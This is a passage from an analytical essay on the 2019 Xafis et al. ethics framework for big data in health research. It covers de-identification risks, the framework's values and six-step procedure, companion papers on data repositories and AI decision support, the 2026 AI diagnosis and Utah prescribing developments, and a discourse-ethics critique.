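The parents whom Xafis interviewed in Adelaide had mostly accepted data linkage without consent because researchers would see only de-identified data. By 2019, Xafis and 11 colleagues held in the Framework that neither de-identification nor individual consent is a sufficient safeguard once researchers combine very large amounts of data. Xafis had had doubts about consent since the thesis, but the loss of confidence in de-identification was new.

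### Why removing names was no longer enough

Data that look anonymous on their own can identify people when compared with other data. The working group thought big data made this more likely because the collections are larger, more varied and faster-moving, while the usual techniques for disguising records suit collections that don't change.

The group distinguishes three risks. Suppose a hospital shares a file of cancer patients without their names but leaves in their ages, jobs and postcodes.

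- Identity disclosure means that somebody matches a record to a person. A neighbour who knows the only 58-year-old vet in the postcode finds her row and reads about her treatment.
- Attribute disclosure means that somebody learns that a person belongs to a group. If two vets of that age live in the postcode and both are in the file, the neighbour can't tell their rows apart but now knows that both have had cancer.
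- Inferential disclosure means that somebody can work out a fact about a person with high confidence. If nearly everyone in the file who took a certain drug relapsed within a year, the neighbour can guess what will happen to a friend who takes it.

Separation of tasks does not prevent any of this, because the revealing details stay in the file. Refusing consent may not protect the friend who takes the drug either, because the friend may not be in the file at all. Xafis and colleagues accept that only a refusal to share data would remove these risks entirely, but that would also mean giving up the benefits of research.

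They also thought that consent was becoming impracticable. People who agree to a study accept its risks, but they can't be well informed about those risks if their data may later pass to many users for unforeseen purposes. Xafis had made much the same argument against "unspecified" consent. The group concluded that researchers needed other ways to protect people.

One recommendation was to pay attention to social licence. The group cites Xafis's 2015 study to show that social licence depends on context, and the interviewees' different answer on the work stress study supports this. The group adds that researchers shouldn't take public acceptance for granted even when individuals have consented.

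Xafis had argued in the thesis that neither privacy nor the common good automatically comes first, and the Framework's values likewise start out with equal weight. Because the Framework has 12 authors, it is impossible to tell how much of this came from Xafis.

### Sixteen values and six steps

Three issues apply to every decision under the Framework: respect for persons, social licence, and vulnerability and power. The group understands respect broadly enough to suit cultures that put less emphasis on individual choice. It thinks organisations show respect largely by explaining what they do with data and listening to the response.

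The authors warn that protecting vulnerable people can backfire. Researchers have often kept pregnant women out of drug trials for their safety, so doctors know little about the effects of many medicines during pregnancy. Records of women who took these medicines while pregnant could help fill that gap, but collecting them creates privacy risks.

The group then lists 16 values. Nine are substantive, meaning a decision's outcome should realise them: harm minimisation, integrity, justice, liberty or autonomy, privacy, proportionality, public benefit, solidarity and stewardship. The other seven are procedural and concern how people reach the decision: accountability, consistency, engagement, reasonableness, reflexivity, transparency and trustworthiness. The table defines the five that matter most in the group's work on medical AI.

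| Value | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Substantive | Acting in line with one's own values and accepted scientific and professional ones |
| Justice | Substantive | Treating people and groups fairly, including in who benefits from data and who bears the burdens |
| Public benefit | Substantive | The overall good that society receives from a project |
| Transparency | Procedural | Openness to public scrutiny of decisions and how people make them |
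| Accountability | Procedural | Letting others examine decisions and hold the decision-makers responsible |

Decision-makers use the values in six steps:

1. State the ethical problem.
2. Identify the relevant values.
3. List the possible actions.
4. Weigh the options in light of the values and the context.
5. Choose the option with the strongest ethical case, and consider how your own interests affected the choice.
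6. Explain the decision openly to everyone with a stake in it.

The fourth step is deliberative balancing, which means deciding, with stated reasons, which of several conflicting values carries more weight in a given case.

Members of the group and other colleagues applied the Framework to six domains in companion papers. An overview booklet by Xafis and colleagues summarises them:

- open data and data repositories;
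- precision medicine, with the case of a hospital that wants to sequence patients' whole genomes routinely;
- data from everyday care, with the case of a drug company that pays for research on its own hepatitis C treatment;
- AI-assisted decisions in healthcare;
- partnerships between public bodies and companies, with the case of the British health service giving Google DeepMind 1.6 million medical records;
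- data that cross between health and other sectors.

### Which value should win?

A committee that follows all six steps may still not know what to do. Sharing data can benefit the public but harm privacy, and Xafis and colleagues write that the Framework "cannot and does not" specify which should take priority. Two committees could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

The authors reply that the alternatives are worse. A theory such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall wellbeing, can give definite answers, but only to people who accept the theory. Values such as justice have some support in many theories, so people with different philosophies can use them together. Even those who can't agree on which value matters most may agree on a fair way to decide. The authors also rule out counting the values on each side. Whoever compromises a value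 has to justify the compromise and limit the resulting harm.

This is a reasonable defence of leaving the values unranked, but it makes the result depend heavily on who is deciding. The authors ask for deep insight and sound judgement at the hardest step, and a committee won't acquire those from a list. The more practical benefit is that a committee has to state its reasons, which others can then challenge.

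### Dr A's promise to patients

*Openness in Big Data and Data Repositories*, a companion paper by Xafis and Labude (2019), gives the fullest demonstration of the six steps. It is about the online collections where researchers deposit data for others to reuse.

In their imaginary case, Dr A has studied drug-resistant bacteria in 2,000 hospital patients, who all agreed that their de-identified data could be "shared for research and teaching purposes". The ethics committee took this to mean talks, papers and teaching, but Dr A's chosen journal requires authors to deposit their data in a repository.

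Xafis and Labude consider five options. Open access would help other researchers most but expose patients to the greatest risk. Answering requests one at a time would hide the data from people who didn't know about the study. Depositing only group totals would honour patients' expectations, though the journal would probably refuse. Asking all 2,000 patients again would show respect but cost money, and some might be unreachable or say no. They choose restricted access, under which a repository checks who is applying and forbids attempts to re-identify anyone.

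They are blunter than the Framework about the limits of consent. Consent lets people accept or refuse the risk of re-identification but doesn't reduce it, and researchers may no longer be justified in promising anonymity. Genetic data make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them once they are public, and they also reveal information about relatives who were never asked.

The last step is the weakest part of the example. Dr A informs the ethics committee and the funder, and might mention the repository on a university website, but does not tell the patients. This is hard to reconcile with a step that requires openness towards everyone with a stake, and with Xafis's argument in the thesis that using data without consent calls for public notice. It is also not obvious that contacting 2,000 people is impracticable, since VALiD's interviewers had telephoned about half that many parents.

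### Software that advises doctors

*AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* (Lysaght, Lim and colleagues, 2019) applies the Framework to clinical decision support systems that learn from data. These systems analyse patient data and offer clinicians a diagnosis, prediction or warning. Xafis was the third of the paper's four authors, and the fourth, Kee Yuan Ngiam, was a surgeon at Singapore's National University Hospital.

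They discuss three examples. In the first, software reads a patient's record as the doctor fills it in and suggests a diagnosis. In the second, software predicts which patients are unlikely to follow their treatment plans, and insurers could use the predictions to set premiums. In the third, software searches the records of a whole health system for possible improvements, such as replacing an expensive branded drug with a cheap generic that works as well.

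Four issues recur in these examples. The authors begin with accountability and transparency, because even engineers can't always explain how a system reached its answer. If a doctor overrides the software and the patient is harmed, a court may ask whether the doctor missed something the software had found. The authors knew of no case that had tested this. They were also unsure how much doctors must tell patients about the software for consent to be informed.

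Another issue is harm to groups. Poorer people tend to have worse health, so a system that learns from their records may classify them as high-risk, and insurers may then charge them more or refuse cover. Privacy laws may not prevent this, since many don't apply to de-identified data. According to the paper, the United States had some legislation against such discrimination and Singapore had none.

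The authors weigh these dangers against the public interest in efficient healthcare. Faster analysis could save money for use elsewhere, but only if information flows freely out of patients' records, which weakens patients' control over it. De-identification again solves only part of the problem, and the authors go further than the Framework by stating that no data can be truly de-identified.

The last issue is doctors' conflicting roles. The software learns better from structured notes than from free text, so doctors collect research data while treating patients. The authors hoped that better design would spare doctors the extra typing.

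In their advice on trusting the software, they compare it to an X-ray machine. Doctors needn't understand the machine's engineering, but they must know how well it performs and where it fails. For AI, they need published figures on how often a system detects a disease that is present and how often it correctly rules one out.

The comparison is helpful, but it conflicts with the paper's advice that clinicians shouldn't rely on a recommendation whose logic they don't understand, which is a much stricter test than knowing an error rate. The comparison is also imperfect because an X-ray machine produces an image for a doctor to interpret, while the software produces an interpretation.

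On responsibility, the authors are clear. A qualified professional should make the final decision and answer for it, whatever the software recommends.

### An intensive-care app in six steps

The paper ends with a case in which a developer offers a hospital an app that predicts which intensive-care patients will survive and recover basic functions. Lysaght and colleagues discuss the case under four headings, but their reasoning can be arranged under the Framework's six steps.

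1. The problem is whether the head of the unit should introduce the app. It could spare dying patients painful treatment that can't help them, but it could also lead doctors to deny treatment to people who might have lived. The hospital would save money too, and the public might suspect that this was the real aim.
2. The main values are professional integrity and public benefit, together with transparency and accountability. Justice matters if the app turns out to be biased against some groups.
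3. The authors consider two actions, adopting the app or not. A hospital could also run the app for a time without showing doctors the predictions, and compare them with what happened.
4. In favour of the app, a prediction that agrees with the doctors' can give them confidence and help families form realistic expectations. Against it, the predictions can fulfil themselves: if doctors stop treatment because the app predicts death, the patient dies and the app appears to have been right. Families may also feel that the doctors have abandoned the patient to a machine.
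5. The authors favour the app as an aid to doctors, provided that its main purpose is better care and that doctors can understand its reasoning when they disagree with it. They don't examine how the hospital's own interests might affect the choice, although the Framework asks for this.
6. The authors have no separate step for communication, but they want doctors to tell patients or families about the app and its limitations.

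The conclusion depends on facts the authors didn't have. They call for research on the app's accuracy before the hospital adopts it, and on how doctors use it when talking to families. They also rely on motive to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable use, yet a hospital that wants both better care and lower costs may not know which is its main aim.

### Does the doctor still have the final say?

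In 2019, Lysaght and colleagues wrote that most jurisdictions didn't allow software to make the final decision. They thought AI was becoming as good as humans at diagnosis, but that humans were still far better at discussing treatment with patients. Two developments in October 2026 tested these views.

Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, requesting information and tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, by the Korean journalist 박 (2026), reports that doctors scored 36% on the 304 difficult cases with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. They scored 47% on the emergency cases.

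These were simulations, so they don't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on research with real patients. The doctors were also generalists, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists. Even so, the gap weakens the argument that doctors should have the final say because of their diagnostic skill. If the software is right much more often, a doctor who overrules it will often be wrong, and the case for human control then depends more on responsibility and patients' values.

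Utah has gone further in practice. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of skin products. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample, which means many patients will receive a prescription that no doctor has looked at.

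Lysaght and colleagues advised against this arrangement. It also involves prescribing, which they thought less suitable for AI than diagnosis. But choosing an acne cream seldom requires the difficult conversations they had in mind, and they limited their rule about the final decision-maker to "this present time". A rule based on the risk of each decision would fit both this pilot and the intensive-care app better than a general division between diagnosis and treatment.

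The pilot also changes who is responsible. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot runs for 12 months and the state relaxes some rules without endorsing the technology. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies from the company under the laws that remain in force. Lysaght and colleagues assigned responsibility to the professional treating the patient, and their paper gives little guidance on cases that no professional has seen.

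### Objections from discourse ethics

In *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* (2026), the philosopher Lozano calls the approach of Lysaght and colleagues "very interesting" but finds two weaknesses. It treats moral decisions as a sequence of reasoned steps, although psychologists have found that people often judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. It also lacks a solid account of why anyone should be obliged to follow its procedure.

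The point about intuition is weaker than it looks, because a structured procedure may be most useful to people who would otherwise trust their first reaction. Decision-makers using the Framework are also meant to consider how their own interests influenced them, but Lozano assessed the AI paper's four-part version, which leaves this out.

The missing foundation is a more serious problem. Lozano turns to discourse ethics, associated with Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, in which a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and equal discussion. On this view, patients and others affected by medical AI should help to shape it. The Framework was deliberately not based on a single theory, so that people with different beliefs could use it, and adopting discourse ethics would make it somewhat less widely usable. Discourse ethics is also hard to apply in intensive care,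 where many patients can't take part in any discussion.

Still, given Lozano's emphasis on those affected, the AI paper has a gap. The Framework's 16 values include engagement, which means that the people concerned have some real influence on a project, but Lysaght and colleagues don't select it for medical AI. In their case study, the head of the unit considers what patients, families and the public might think without asking any of them. Xafis's interviews and the VALiD citizens' jury had shown ways to find out what people think.

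### AI in the SHAPES programme

AI has since become one of three focus areas for SHAPES, alongside clinical research and new treatments. The NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics says the programme will produce ethical guidance for Singapore's healthcare providers on adopting AI tools that assist with decisions. It names efficiency, transparency, accountability, liability and bias in training data as issues from earlier SHAPES work, all of which appear in the 2019 paper.

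The centre's description is undated, and the latest event listed with it took place in March 2023. The accompanying publications include no such guidance, but the latest is from 2021, so SHAPES may have issued some since then.
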